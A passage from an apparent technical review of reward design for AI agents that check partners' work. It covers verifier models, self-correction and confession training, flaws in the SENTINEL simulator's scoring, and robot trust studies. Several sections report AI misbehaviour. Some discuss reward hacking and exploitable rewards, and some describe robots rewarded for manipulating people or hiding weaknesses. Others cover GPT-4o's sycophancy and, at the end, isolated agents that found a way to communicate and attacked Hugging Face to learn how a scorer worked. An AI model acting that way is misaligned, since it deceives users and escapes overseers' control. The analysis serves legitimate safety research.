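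During that training, the judge disagreed with the true outcome in 18.6% of runs but sent the probe in only 4.3%. Successful runs that it rejected account for at most 4.6 of those 18.6 percentage points, so most of its mistakes were failed runs that it accepted without checking, which are the errors that checks are supposed to catch in a delegated job.

### Checking a few steps of a long run

A small model can also be trained without reinforcement learning to choose which steps to check. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate GPT-5.6's ratings of coding agents' actions. The small model scores each action before the agent carries it out. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives, and the small model picks the best. The agent has to propose alternatives at fewer than 4% of steps.

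The table shows how many of 500 software problems two agents solved, in percent, and the cost relative to running each agent without checks.

| Method | MiniMax-M2.7, solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, solved | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No checks | 75.5 | 1.00 | 72.6 | 1.00 |
| Selected steps, trained small model | 77.2 | 1.09 | 74.3 | 1.13 |
| Selected steps, untrained small model | 76.9 | 1.20 | 73.6 | 1.17 |
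| Every step, untrained small model | 76.4 | 2.26 | 72.5 | 2.03 |
| Every step, agent's own model | 75.3 | 3.35 | 72.7 | 3.99 |
| Best of three whole runs, agent's own model | 75.9 | 3.50 | 74.3 | 4.19 |

A cheaper trained version solved 76.9% of problems with MiniMax at 1.05 times the cost. Checking every step cost at least twice as much as not checking and solved fewer problems than selective checking. One likely reason is that each comparison can replace a good action with a worse one.

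The gains are small, though. An improvement of 1.7 points amounts to eight or nine problems, and results typically varied by about a point between runs. Zou and colleagues also count the small model as free to run, and they tuned its threshold for MiniMax on problems from the same benchmark. The savings from selective checking are much clearer than the improvement in quality, and training the small model mainly reduced the number of checks.

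### Adding uncertainty to the reward

TRUST, a method from Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, trains an agent to choose between answering directly, calling a tool, asking the user for information and saying that it can't help. The reward is

R = R_fmt + R_ans + cR_cls,

where R_fmt scores the format, R_ans the content and R_cls the choice among the four options. The coefficient c lies between 0 and 1. It depends on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a model finds a piece of text, and is high when the model finds its wrong decisions less likely than the correct one.

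On When2Call, a benchmark of such choices, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% before training, 72.5% after ordinary GRPO and 80.8% with TRUST. Ordinary GRPO made the model less likely to use tools. Unsupported tool calls fell from 41.5% to 5.7%, but direct answers in cases that needed a different response rose from 17.1% to 24.8%. With TRUST, these false direct answers fell to 5.1%, but unsupported calls were more frequent than with ordinary GRPO, at 17.8%. Whether this is an improvement for a delegated job depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

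Ordinary GRPO also made the model's certainty a worse guide to whether its decisions were right. The perplexity distributions for right and wrong decisions overlapped by 34.5% before training, 70.2% after GRPO and 35.3% with TRUST. The formula doesn't explain this result well, because every response to the same prompt gets the same c, so the reward can't favor a response that shows more doubt. The coefficient only changes how much the choice counts relative to format and content, and it makes the choice count least when the model is most certain of its mistakes.

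### Rewards for finding errors

If an agent is rewarded for detecting errors but not penalized for false reports, its best strategy is to report everything, just as guessing is the best strategy on a test with no penalty for wrong answers.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize code, using people's ratings of its critiques. It caught more inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters. Longer critiques found more real problems but also reported more imaginary ones. The researchers could adjust this trade-off with a search procedure, but they could not remove it. Newer models can do much better without being trained as critics, as Claude Haiku 5.5 did in Mahmud's test of hardware designs.

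A model can also judge work with high accuracy by rejecting most of it. In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems and, as a separate task, to score their own solutions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way judged its solutions with an average accuracy of 74.5%, compared with 26.8% for a model trained only to solve problems. But it solved only 24.4% of the problems, so calling every solution wrong would have been about as accurate. On the AIME competition, it solved 2.9% of the problems and judged 85% of its solutions correctly, which is worse than if it had rejected them all.

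The larger models show more skill. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 42.9% of problems and correctly judged 69.2% of its own solutions. Rejecting every solution would have been correct about 57% of the time. Its solve rate was only 1.2 points higher than with ordinary training.

A reward for correcting errors can encourage an agent to make errors first. Suppose a model gets two attempts at a problem, with scores r₁ and r₂ of 0 or 1, and earns

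r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁).

Two right answers earn 2 points, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 point plus a bonus of α. If α is greater than 1 and training credits both attempts with the total, the model should learn to answer wrongly first and then correctly.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses a bonus of this kind in a method called SCoRe. The method was mainly meant to prevent a different failure, in which models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts learned to give their best answer first and then change almost nothing. SCoRe therefore first trains the model to improve its second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's behavior, then adds the bonus in a second stage.

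On mathematics problems, the original model got 52.6% right on the first attempt but only 41.4% on the second, because it often replaced right answers with wrong ones. After training with SCoRe, it got 60.0% right on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. The rise in first-attempt accuracy is evidence that the model wasn't deliberately making mistakes on the first attempt in order to fix them on the second. Self-correction improved mostly because the model spoiled fewer right answers. The share of problems on which it did so fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share on which it fixed a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

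Liu and colleagues score solutions and judgments in separate runs. This avoids giving the model an incentive to make errors, because a wrong solution earns no reward for being easy to judge.

### Confessions

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (December 2025) applied the same separation to honesty about misconduct. They trained GPT-5 Thinking to write a report after its answer, listing the instructions it should have followed and stating whether it followed them. A judge model scores only the honesty of this report, and the score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a test keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets an additional reward for admitting it.

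An orchestrator trained this way could report that it had accepted a partner's result without checking it. If reporting this lowered its completion or detection score, the orchestrator would have an incentive to leave it out.

The researchers tested the model in situations designed to provoke misbehavior, including reward hacking and scheming. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. This figure depends on both how often the model misbehaved and how often it then failed to confess. It would be the same if the model misbehaved in half of all cases and failed to confess in about 9% of those, or misbehaved in a tenth of all cases and failed to confess in 44% of those. The model often confessed even before this training, and the training improved its honesty only modestly.

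Confessions reveal misconduct but do not prevent it. They also depend on the model knowing that it did something wrong, and in many of the cases where the model failed to confess, it apparently did not know. An agent can admit that it skipped a check, but it can't report a partner's error that it never noticed. The method depends on the truth being the easiest way to satisfy the judge, which is less certain when the judge has no independent evidence of what happened.

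A developer can use confessions to decide which runs a person should review. Using them to penalize the answers would remove the separation between the two that lets the model confess without losing reward. More generally, training a model against a detector of misbehavior can make its misbehavior harder to detect without stopping it.

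## Simulated delegation tasks

In a simulation, the designer knows which results are wrong, including errors that everyone might miss in real work, and can therefore measure how well a policy decides what to trust. The designer can also test the reward by checking which behavior scores well. SENTINEL, the hackathon project that supplied the refactoring job, is tiny, and all its partners follow scripts. But its formula, code and evaluation logs are public, so anyone can check which behavior it rewards.

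### What SENTINEL's weights imply

On the hardest task, the agent has 45 steps for twenty subtasks, according to the project's configuration file, *sentinel-env*. The most accurate partner takes two steps per subtask, the others take one, and a check adds one more. The specialist is right 95% of the time in its own field and 10% of the time elsewhere. Another partner starts at 95% accuracy and loses 15 percentage points with each reuse. The run ends if the agent accepts the saboteur's work unchecked on a subtask with stakes of 0.85 or more.

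In the final score, completion has a weight of 0.35, detection 0.30, trust calibration 0.25, and efficiency 0.10. Detection is the share of sabotage attempts that the agent catches, and efficiency is the share of the 45 steps left unused.

Suppose seven subtasks have high stakes and the saboteur gets all seven, while one-step partners do the rest correctly. Suppose also that a check always catches sabotage, that unchecked sabotage leaves its subtask undone, and that trust calibration is 0.90 throughout.

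| Policy | Steps | Completion | Detection | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checks all 20 results | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.886 |
| Checks the 7 high-stakes results | 27 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.915 |
| Checks 6 of those 7 | 26 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.857 |

Thirteen needless checks lower the score by 0.029, and one missed sabotage lowers it by 0.058. Checking everything would therefore score higher than a selective policy that misses more than about one sabotage every two runs, even before counting the runs that a missed sabotage ends early. The step limit restricts checking more than the efficiency weight does. Delegating a subtask to the most accurate partner and checking the result takes three steps, so an agent that did this every time would run out of steps after fifteen subtasks.

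### The score in the logs

XcodeAddy ran four policies 30 times on each of three tasks. The first acts at random. The second is a heuristic that always uses the partner with the highest trust score and checks that partner's work only if the stakes are high and the trust score is below 0.60. The third is a language model trained with GRPO. The fourth is a near-ideal policy, written by hand, that has access to the saboteur's identity.

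| Policy | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.764 | 0.647 | 0.661 | 0.690 |
| Heuristic | 0.850 | 0.750 | 0.745 | 0.782 |
| Trained | 0.850 | 0.750 | 0.764 | 0.788 |
| Near-ideal | 0.901 | 0.764 | 0.857 | 0.841 |

On the easy and medium tasks, the trained policy's averages equal the heuristic's to four decimal places. The policy almost certainly took the same actions as the heuristic, either because it had learned the heuristic or because the evaluation code fell back on it. Only the hard task provides evidence that training improved on the heuristic. The gain there is 0.019, about a sixth of the distance from the heuristic to the near-ideal policy, with no margin of error given.

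The logged score of a run is its total reward divided by one more than the number of actions, so these scores come only partly from the published four-part formula. In one near-ideal run on the hard task, the agent took 20 actions and collected a total reward of 18.81, which divided by 21 gives a logged score of 0.896. The formula gives 0.894 for the same run, but that value is only one of the 21 in the average, so it has less than 5% of the weight.

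The other 20 numbers are rewards for single actions, and they follow a different formula. It gives a weight of 0.32 to a correct result, 0.33 to handling high stakes well, and 0.10 each to efficiency, the partner's confidence and the sensible use of checks. The last 0.05 depends on whether a specialist is working in its own field. (XcodeAddy's notes attribute the logs to a second version of SENTINEL, which simulates a cluster of graphics processors, but the rewards match the code of the simpler version.)

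Averaging reduces the effect of the published weights. For example, the 0.25 weight on trust calibration amounts to about 0.012 in a run of 20 actions. Averaging also changes the value of checking. With the same assumptions as before and the high-stakes subtasks last, the logged scores for the three policies in the first table would be 0.879, 0.918 and 0.875. Checking everything now scores barely higher than missing one sabotage, so a designer who chose the weights by studying the four-part formula would have misjudged the trade-off.

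### More reward for less work

A subtask that the agent never reaches doesn't enter the average. On the easy task, with ten subtasks and 15 steps, the near-ideal policy uses the slow, accurate partner and runs out of steps after eight subtasks. In one run it got all eight right and scored 0.962. In another, the heuristic completed all ten subtasks in ten steps and also scored 0.962. Over 30 runs, the near-ideal policy had the highest score, although it completed only 72% of the subtasks, compared with 76% for random play and 84% for the heuristic.

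The easy task has no four-part final score that could correct this. The code counts the reward for the last action twice instead.

Adding up the rewards instead of averaging them would favor making mistakes first, because an agent that gets a subtask wrong may try once more, and the failed attempt still earns about 0.3. On the hard task, a near-ideal run with three failed attempts collected 19.59 in total, while a run with none collected 18.81, even though both finished all twenty subtasks. Averaging favors runs that don't reach every subtask. Counting only the last attempt at each subtask and dividing by the fixed number of subtasks would avoid both problems.

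### Detection without detecting anything

Only the hard task has an active saboteur. On the other two, the code sets the detection rate to 1.0 by default, which inflates the averages across tasks. Random play averages 79% across the three tasks but detects 38% of sabotage on the hard task. The heuristic averages 92% and detects 75% on the hard task.

Even the 75% may overstate the heuristic's ability to detect the saboteur. A single correct result raises a partner's trust score from 0.50 to at least 0.67, which is above XcodeAddy's threshold for skipping the check, so the heuristic will rarely check a partner that started well, as the saboteur always does. But a run on the hard task also counts as perfect detection if the saboteur never gets high-stakes work. Some of the 75% probably comes from runs in which the heuristic happened to rely on another partner and avoided the saboteur without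 detecting it.

On the hard task, the near-ideal policy's step counts and rewards match those of a policy that gives the high-stakes subtasks to the saboteur and checks the results. This strategy earns a high reward in SENTINEL because checked work from the saboteur takes two steps, the same as unchecked work from the most accurate partner, and was always correct in these runs. The accurate partner is wrong 10% of the time. Checking the saboteur also earns 0.042 more reward than a successful delegation to an honest partner at the same point in the run.

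A real orchestrator should not send its most critical work to a known saboteur, because a real check can miss things. XcodeAddy wrote this policy by hand, so it doesn't show training finding an exploit. But the reward favors the behavior, and a model trained on that reward for long enough could learn it.

A larger problem is that SENTINEL's checks provide almost no information. The simulator updates a partner's trust score with the true outcome of each result, whether or not the agent checked it. If an ordinary result is wrong, the subtask comes up for a second attempt. The agent therefore learns about ordinary mistakes without checking, although finding them is the main reason a real orchestrator would check. Checking doesn't fix them either. On the easy task, several rewards from random play match the formula's value for a result that was checked and still wrong.

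According to XcodeAddy's notes, the agent's own work is always correct, so it never has to judge its own ability. It only has to deal with one particular saboteur.

### Calibration without stating a confidence

The agent in SENTINEL never states how confident it is. The simulator keeps a trust score for each partner and raises or lowers it after each result, with high-stakes results counting up to three times as much as others. The trust calibration component is

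1 − 4 × (average squared difference between trust score and true reliability),

with a minimum of zero. It resembles a Brier score, but it evaluates the simulator's bookkeeping. The policy can influence it only by choosing which partners get work.

On the hard task, random play had slightly better trust calibration than the heuristic (0.753 against 0.738). The near-ideal policy reached about 0.93 in runs where it gave no work to three of the five partners. The trust scores for those three stayed at the starting value of 0.50, which must have been fairly close to their true reliabilities on average. A high calibration score can therefore come from a starting value that happens to be close to the true reliabilities.

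The rewards for single actions also include a confidence alignment component, which lowers the reward when a partner states high confidence and turns out to be wrong. This may teach the agent to avoid overconfident partners, but it can't teach the agent to report its own uncertainty. The limit on the weight of a Brier penalty was derived for policies that state their own confidence. It doesn't apply here because the agent states no confidence for the reward to distort.

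The project's public dashboard, *SYS.CORE // SENTINEL v2.4.1 // MARL FRAMEWORK*, lists a "trust accuracy" of 92%, compared with 61% for a baseline. The evaluation logs contain no measure of that name.

### Exploits that are only possible

The flaws described so far appear in the logs or follow directly from the code. Other weaknesses are possible exploits that nobody has observed in a trained policy.

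At high stakes, checking an honest partner's work earns 0.02 more than accepting it, before the small penalty for the extra step. A policy could collect this bonus on every high-stakes subtask without learning anything about its partners. At low stakes, checking a partner with a decent trust score loses 0.03, so the reward discourages checking everything. But SENTINEL's composite has no term for false alarms, because its checks never reject correct work. Training there would therefore not teach a policy to balance catching errors against rejecting correct work, the trade-off that made GPT-4.1 a poor reviewer of hardware designs.

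A policy could also use up its steps on low-stakes subtasks and never reach the high-stakes ones, which come last in the near-ideal runs. It would lose some of the completion score, but this would lower the average only slightly, and its detection rate could stay at its default of 1.0.

Other simulations make information harder to get. In *OpenSec* (2026), an agent responds to a cyberattack with a default limit of 15 steps, and the attack progresses until the agent contains it. Investigating therefore uses up steps and can also allow more harm. The evidence comes from sources at three levels of reliability, and the score depends on what the agent does rather than what it claims.

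### Scoring a decision by its expected cost

Chu and Huang avoid many of SENTINEL's problems by not using a composite. Their benchmark has 324 scenarios, each with three consecutive decisions. The tasks range from choosing between conflicting advice to scheduling shared resources. The prompt specifies how likely each partner is to be good, how partners can change, what each action reveals and what everything costs.

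With all this specified, a computer can work out the best action by starting from the last decision and going backward. Let h be everything the model has seen so far and a an action it could take. The action's expected total cost is

Q(h, a) = expected cost now + expected cost of the best decisions afterward.

The best action has the lowest Q. The regret of any other action is its Q minus that minimum, which is how much worse the model should expect to do by choosing that action and then playing perfectly.

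In one scenario, a team working with an archive can test a junior source for 0.30. The test lowers later costs by only 0.046 on average, so its regret is about 0.25. Six of the seven models chose to test. Gemini 3.8 Flash then saw the test succeed and made the best choices for the rest of the scenario, so its later decisions alone would not reveal that testing was a mistake.

The next table shows how often each model made the best decision, how often it did so at all three stages of a scenario, and its average regret as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst action.

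| Model | Best decision (%) | Best at all three stages (%) | Regret (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0 | 96.9 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2 | 81.5 | 3.72 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0 | 74.7 | 2.96 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1 | 77.8 | 1.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0 | 62.3 | 6.68 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0 | 56.5 | 5.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9 | 58.3 | 7.99 |

GPT-5.6 Sol made no mistakes in 314 of the 324 scenarios. The ranking of the other models depends on the measure. Gemini made the best decision more often than DeepSeek, but its mistakes were worse, so its average regret was three times as high. Accuracy scores count a nearly optimal choice and a disastrous one as equal errors.

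### Too many checks and too little learning

The most common problem was needless checking. In the 32 scenarios where the best choice was to skip a test, Claude Sonnet 5 ran one 29 times and Gemini 26 times. Six models did this repeatedly, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the exception.

In these scenarios, the agent may replace one of two partners after the first stage. All but one of the 108 needless tests were on the partner that was certain to stay. The mistake is understandable because what the agent learns about that partner stays relevant, but the information wasn't worth a test, and in 61 cases it had no value at all. Some models also skipped useful tests. Haiku did so in 8 of 42 cases and Qwen in 5.

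Rewarding checks would encourage most of these models to check more, when they should check less. Penalizing every check to improve efficiency might not help either, because the models still need to make the worthwhile ones.

An agent can also learn about a partner from the outcomes of its own choices, and some models that readily bought tests were poor at this. In 15 scenarios, the best first move costs slightly more immediately but reveals information that helps with later decisions. In one, the agent chooses between two advisers' routes. Reserving both costs 1.837 on average, but the agent then learns only that at least one route worked. Relying on a single adviser costs 1.860 and shows whether that adviser was right. Over all three decisions, the expected cost is 8.68 if the agent starts with a single adviser and 9.28 if it starts with both. Sonnet and Haiku reserved both.

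Sonnet made the best first move in only 1 of the 15 scenarios. Chu and Huang paired seven of them with versions in which the agent could instead buy an explicit audit, and Sonnet bought it all seven times. In the original versions of those seven, it took the immediate saving every time. Counting its checks would have suggested a strong preference for information, but Sonnet mostly chose information when it was labeled as a test.

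Better estimates of the partners didn't reliably fix these decisions. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities implied by the rules and the history. Haiku corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of six and made three new ones. Ding and colleagues' coding model did benefit from being given probabilities, but it had learned to use them during reinforcement learning. Accurate estimates of a partner seem to be of limited use to a model that hasn't learned to act on them.

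### What expected-cost scoring requires

Expected cost measures checks and errors in the same unit, like the cost formula in "When checking is worth its cost". It would also remove several faults of SENTINEL's score. An agent that never meets a saboteur would get no credit for detecting one, and unfinished work would be penalized. Sending work to a saboteur would earn no bonus, so it would make sense only if the checked result had the lowest expected cost.

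Regret would also have an advantage as a training reward because it depends on what was likely when the agent decided, so luck later in the run wouldn't penalize a sensible check or reward blind trust. Each decision could also receive its own score instead of sharing one with the whole run. Chu and Huang tested only finished models, so whether such training would work is an open question.

However, the calculation only works in a fully specified world. The benchmark's scenarios have only three decisions each, but together they contain 10,652 decision points and 75,772 possible pieces of feedback. A job with twenty subtasks and five changing partners would have far more. The designer would also have to know how reliable each partner is and how serious each failure would be. Chu and Huang chose these values themselves for the benchmark.

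The models don't read any code or documents from their partners either. They receive the rules and outcomes and have to reason about probabilities and costs. GPT-5.6 Sol's result is good evidence that a current model, given the numbers, can decide when to check a partner's work. The result doesn't show whether the model could estimate those numbers in a real project, or spot an error once it decided to look.

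A smaller weakness of the regret percentages is that a mistake with little at stake can count as much as one with a lot at stake, because regret is divided by the gap between the best and worst action. Chu and Huang need this division to compare scenarios with different cost scales, but a developer with a single job should use the undivided cost.

In a larger simulator such as SENTINEL, a designer could estimate regret by saving the state before a decision and running each action many times from there, without calculating every possibility. Real systems, such as the live computers in *VeriCUA*, rarely allow this.

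## Studies with people and records from deployed systems

Simulated partners follow fixed rules, but people change how they treat an agent as they watch it work. Someone who distrusts a robot interrupts it even when it would have succeeded, and someone who trusts it too much lets it fail. Robotics researchers have therefore built human trust into robots' decisions. Some robots estimate trust only to do the job better, while others are rewarded for gaining it.

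### Robots that estimate trust

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people clear a table with a robot arm. Each time the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or pick up the object instead. The team's reward depended on the object and the outcome:

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
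| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water bottle (three of them) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

The robot received no reward for the person's trust. It estimated that trust from the person's behavior, using a model fitted to data from 222 online participants. In that model, people with little trust often stop the robot from touching the glass but let it move the bottles, so the robot moved the bottles first and the glass last. A comparison robot, whose model left out trust, started with the glass.

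The trust-aware robot's teams earned significantly more, both in an online test with 201 people who watched videos and in a laboratory test with 20 people. In the laboratory, people interrupted the robot 71% less often when it reached for the glass and never when it reached for the can. Average trust didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the gain came from attempting the risky object at a better moment.

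The robot in these tests never failed, so every interruption was a mistake. The tests therefore can't show whether the method stops people from relying on a robot too much. Chen and colleagues studied that case only by calculation, for a robot that breaks the glass 90% of the time. Letting the robot try earns −7.8 on average, while stepping in earns 0. They also reduced the reward for a bottle to 0.3 and allowed the robot to fail on purpose. If the person seemed too trusting, the robot's best policy was to drop the bottles so that the person would step in at the glass. Dropping all three bottles gives up a reward of 0.9, which is worthwhile if it raises the chance of an interruption by more than about 12 percentage points.

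This gives the person an accurate view of how the robot handles the glass but a false view of how it handles bottles. The robot arm couldn't speak, but a language model could warn the person that it will probably break the glass.

A policy that maximized trust instead of task reward started with the glass, partly because people trust the robot least at the beginning and would probably step in before seeing it fail. Rewarding trust thus gave the robot an incentive to hide a weakness. In simulated runs, this policy earned an average task reward of −1.65, compared with −1.36 for the policy that maximized task reward.

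Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, gave a robot the option to ask for help. The robot collected objects from simulated grocery shelves while a person supervised. A success earned 3 points, a failure −4, a request for help 1 and an interruption 0. The robot succeeded with 97% of easy objects and 75% of hard ones.

If the person doesn't interrupt, the robot's attempt at a hard object earns an average of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points, slightly more than asking for help. But people with low trust let such attempts go ahead only about 43% of the time, which lowers the average to 0.54 points. The best policy was to ask for help with a hard object unless the robot was more than 73% sure that the person's trust was high.

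Eighteen people worked with both this robot and one that never asked for help. Their median score was 84 with the first and 69 with the second, and their average trust on a questionnaire was 50.7 and 44.9. Based on the study's own probabilities, a robot that nobody ever interrupted would average about 81 points and one that never asked would average about 76, so luck probably widened the gap in scores. Mangalindan and colleagues didn't test a robot that always asks for help with hard objects, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of estimating trust from the benefit of asking.

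### Robots rewarded for gaining trust

In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021), a simulated robot scouts 15 sites and advises a person whether to put on protective gear before entering each one. The reward is a weighted sum of penalties for injury and lost time. The simulation compares the assumption that people who distrust the robot fall back on their own judgment with the assumption that they do the opposite of what it recommends.

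Under the second assumption, a reward for performance alone favors manipulation. If trust is 0.2, the person follows the advice 20% of the time and does the opposite 80% of the time, so the robot gets better results by giving wrong advice. The wrong advice also lowers trust further, which makes the person more likely to do the opposite at the next site. Even when trust is neutral, the robot does better by lowering it, because a failure in this model counts twice as much as a success.

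The proposed remedy is a bonus whenever the advice turns out to be right. This bonus falls from about 30 points at the first site to almost nothing at the last. For comparison, wearing gear needlessly loses 44 points, and going without it when there is a threat loses 49. The table shows the average mission reward for an accurate robot that expects distrustful people to do the opposite of what it advises, with final trust in parentheses.

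| Starting trust | What a distrustful person really does | Performance only | With trust bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.67 | The opposite | −798 (0.60) | −801 (0.63) |
| 0.67 | Uses own judgment | −716 (0.60) | −698 (0.63) |
| 0.33 | The opposite | −768 (0.22) | −833 (0.35) |
| 0.33 | Uses own judgment | −809 (0.22) | −763 (0.35) |

The bonus barely lowers the robot's score when trust starts high. When trust starts low, it lowers the score by 65 points if the robot is right about the person and raises it by 46 if the robot is wrong. But a robot that correctly expected people to use their own judgment didn't manipulate them, and it scored −711 without any bonus. In that case, a better model of the person helped more than the bonus did. No people took part in the simulation, so it can't show how often people do the opposite of what a robot advises.

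The same researchers later looked for a way to limit how much performance such a bonus can sacrifice. In *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023), the trust reward is potential-based, like the shaping rewards that Ng, Harada and Russell studied. Over N rounds with discount factor γ, the payments for changes in Φ, the number attached to each state, add up to

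γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(first state).

Here Φ grows with the person's good experiences and isn't zero at the end, so the reward can change which policy is best. If the final value of Φ can vary by at most ε/γᴺ, the robot never gives up more than ε in expected task reward. In simulation, a limit of 30 made the robot give honest advice in more situations, and a limit of 300 made it do so in most.

With the larger limit, low-trust states had a higher value than high-trust ones under the combined reward. The higher value comes from subtracting Φ at the current state. The robot received the matching amount when it entered that state, so it gains nothing by lowering trust during a run. The effect would matter if the robot could choose whom to work with at the start, because its total reward would be higher with people who had little good experience of it.

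In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) gave a similar bonus to a drone that advised 45 people as they each searched 100 virtual houses. Every participant's drone had the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether it helped. Trust followed the drone's record predictably in some participants, swung widely in others, and stayed low in a third group.

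These bonuses pay for advice that proved right, whether or not the person's trust rises. That makes them hard to earn by flattery. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, also use a substitute for trust, in a controller for a self-driving car that repeatedly merges in front of the same driver. The cost it minimizes includes

β × influence cost + (1 − β) × trust cost,

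with a separate constraint on task performance. The influence cost rises when the driver comes to expect the car to give way. The trust cost penalizes erratic driving. In tests with people, the controller performed about as well as earlier ones that kept drivers guessing, and people trusted it significantly more. The weight β makes the compromise visible, but the influence term still rewards the car for shaping what the driver believes about it.

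Rewarding trust directly would be riskier. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) found that when a delivery robot failed, denying the failure best prevented a loss of trust, while a long explanation worked best once trust was already low. Training a robot to maximize trust would therefore give it an incentive to deny its failures, though the study did not train one this way.

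### More trust without better results

An agent can also gain trust by adopting the user's priorities. Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this on a similar search mission, where the robot's reward weighed the person's health against time. One version of the robot kept its own weights, another learned the person's weights but used them only to predict the person's behavior, and a third adopted the person's weights as its own.

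In the first experiment, with 30 people, the robot started from a good estimate of how people usually weigh the two goals. Adopting each person's weights made no significant difference to trust. In the second, with 24 people, it started without that estimate:

| Measure | Own weights | Learned, not adopted | Adopted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Advice followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
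| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Trust and compliance rose sharply, but the differences in performance were not statistically significant. With 24 people and widely varying scores, the experiment could have missed a real improvement of several points. Still, a designer who judged teamwork by trust or compliance would have inferred a much larger gain than the performance results supported.

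An experiment on appropriate reliance has to measure separately how often people accept correct results and how often they accept wrong ones. Suppose a confidence display leads people to accept 90% of correct results instead of 70%, and 50% of wrong ones instead of 30%. They now rely on the agent more, but they are no better at telling its correct results from its wrong ones. Bhat and Shi counted only how often people followed the advice overall, and Chen and colleagues' robot never failed, so neither study measured both rates.

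The same test applies to an agent trained with a Brier penalty. None of these robots stated a probability that its own work or advice was right. The shelf robot came closest by asking for help, which signalled when the supervisor should take over. If an agent instead states 70% confidence, the person has to make that decision and may ignore the number or apply the wrong threshold. The gains from asking for help therefore don't show that people would use calibrated percentages well.

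### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. A reward based directly on users' approval contributed to this behavior. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training combined several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

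A weighted sum can easily behave this way, though some of OpenAI's changes were not rewards. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.20 higher than a flattering one under the existing reward, and three new components each reduce that lead by 0.08 after weighting. With any one of them added, the honest answer still scores 0.12 higher, but with all three it scores 0.04 lower. The ranking reverses even though the weight on the original reward is unchanged, and testing the components one at a time would not reveal the problem. Testing the complete sum therefore becomes more important as a designer adds components.

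OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. The model did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, so this one partly tested the model on the same kind of signal used to train it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and went ahead with the release. Verma's search agent had a similar problem, which showed up only in a measure that was not part of the reward. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for flattery and allow concerns about behavior to block a launch, even when the metrics look good.

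Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, group flattery with long-windedness and needless formatting as surface features that raise a score without improving the work. A delegating agent could learn similar behavior if the project's owner rated its reports, because the owner may prefer a report that all twenty subtasks are finished to one that three still need checking.

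OpenAI didn't publish the reward weights, define the primary signal or report a comparison with and without the user ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the new reward and how much from the other changes. Developers have sometimes disclosed more about individual components. OpenAI's research on confessions explains how a separate reward for honesty works, and Beam's developers describe a token budget that depends on the requested effort. But readers can't work out a component's weight relative to the others from its form alone.

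### How far agents go for a score

Automatic scores don't reward agents for pleasing users, but agents can pursue them in harmful ways too. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

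Two staff members of the evaluation group METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Stealing the answers seemed to be a lesser motive. The agents' reasoning showed that they knew the attack was unethical and outside their task.

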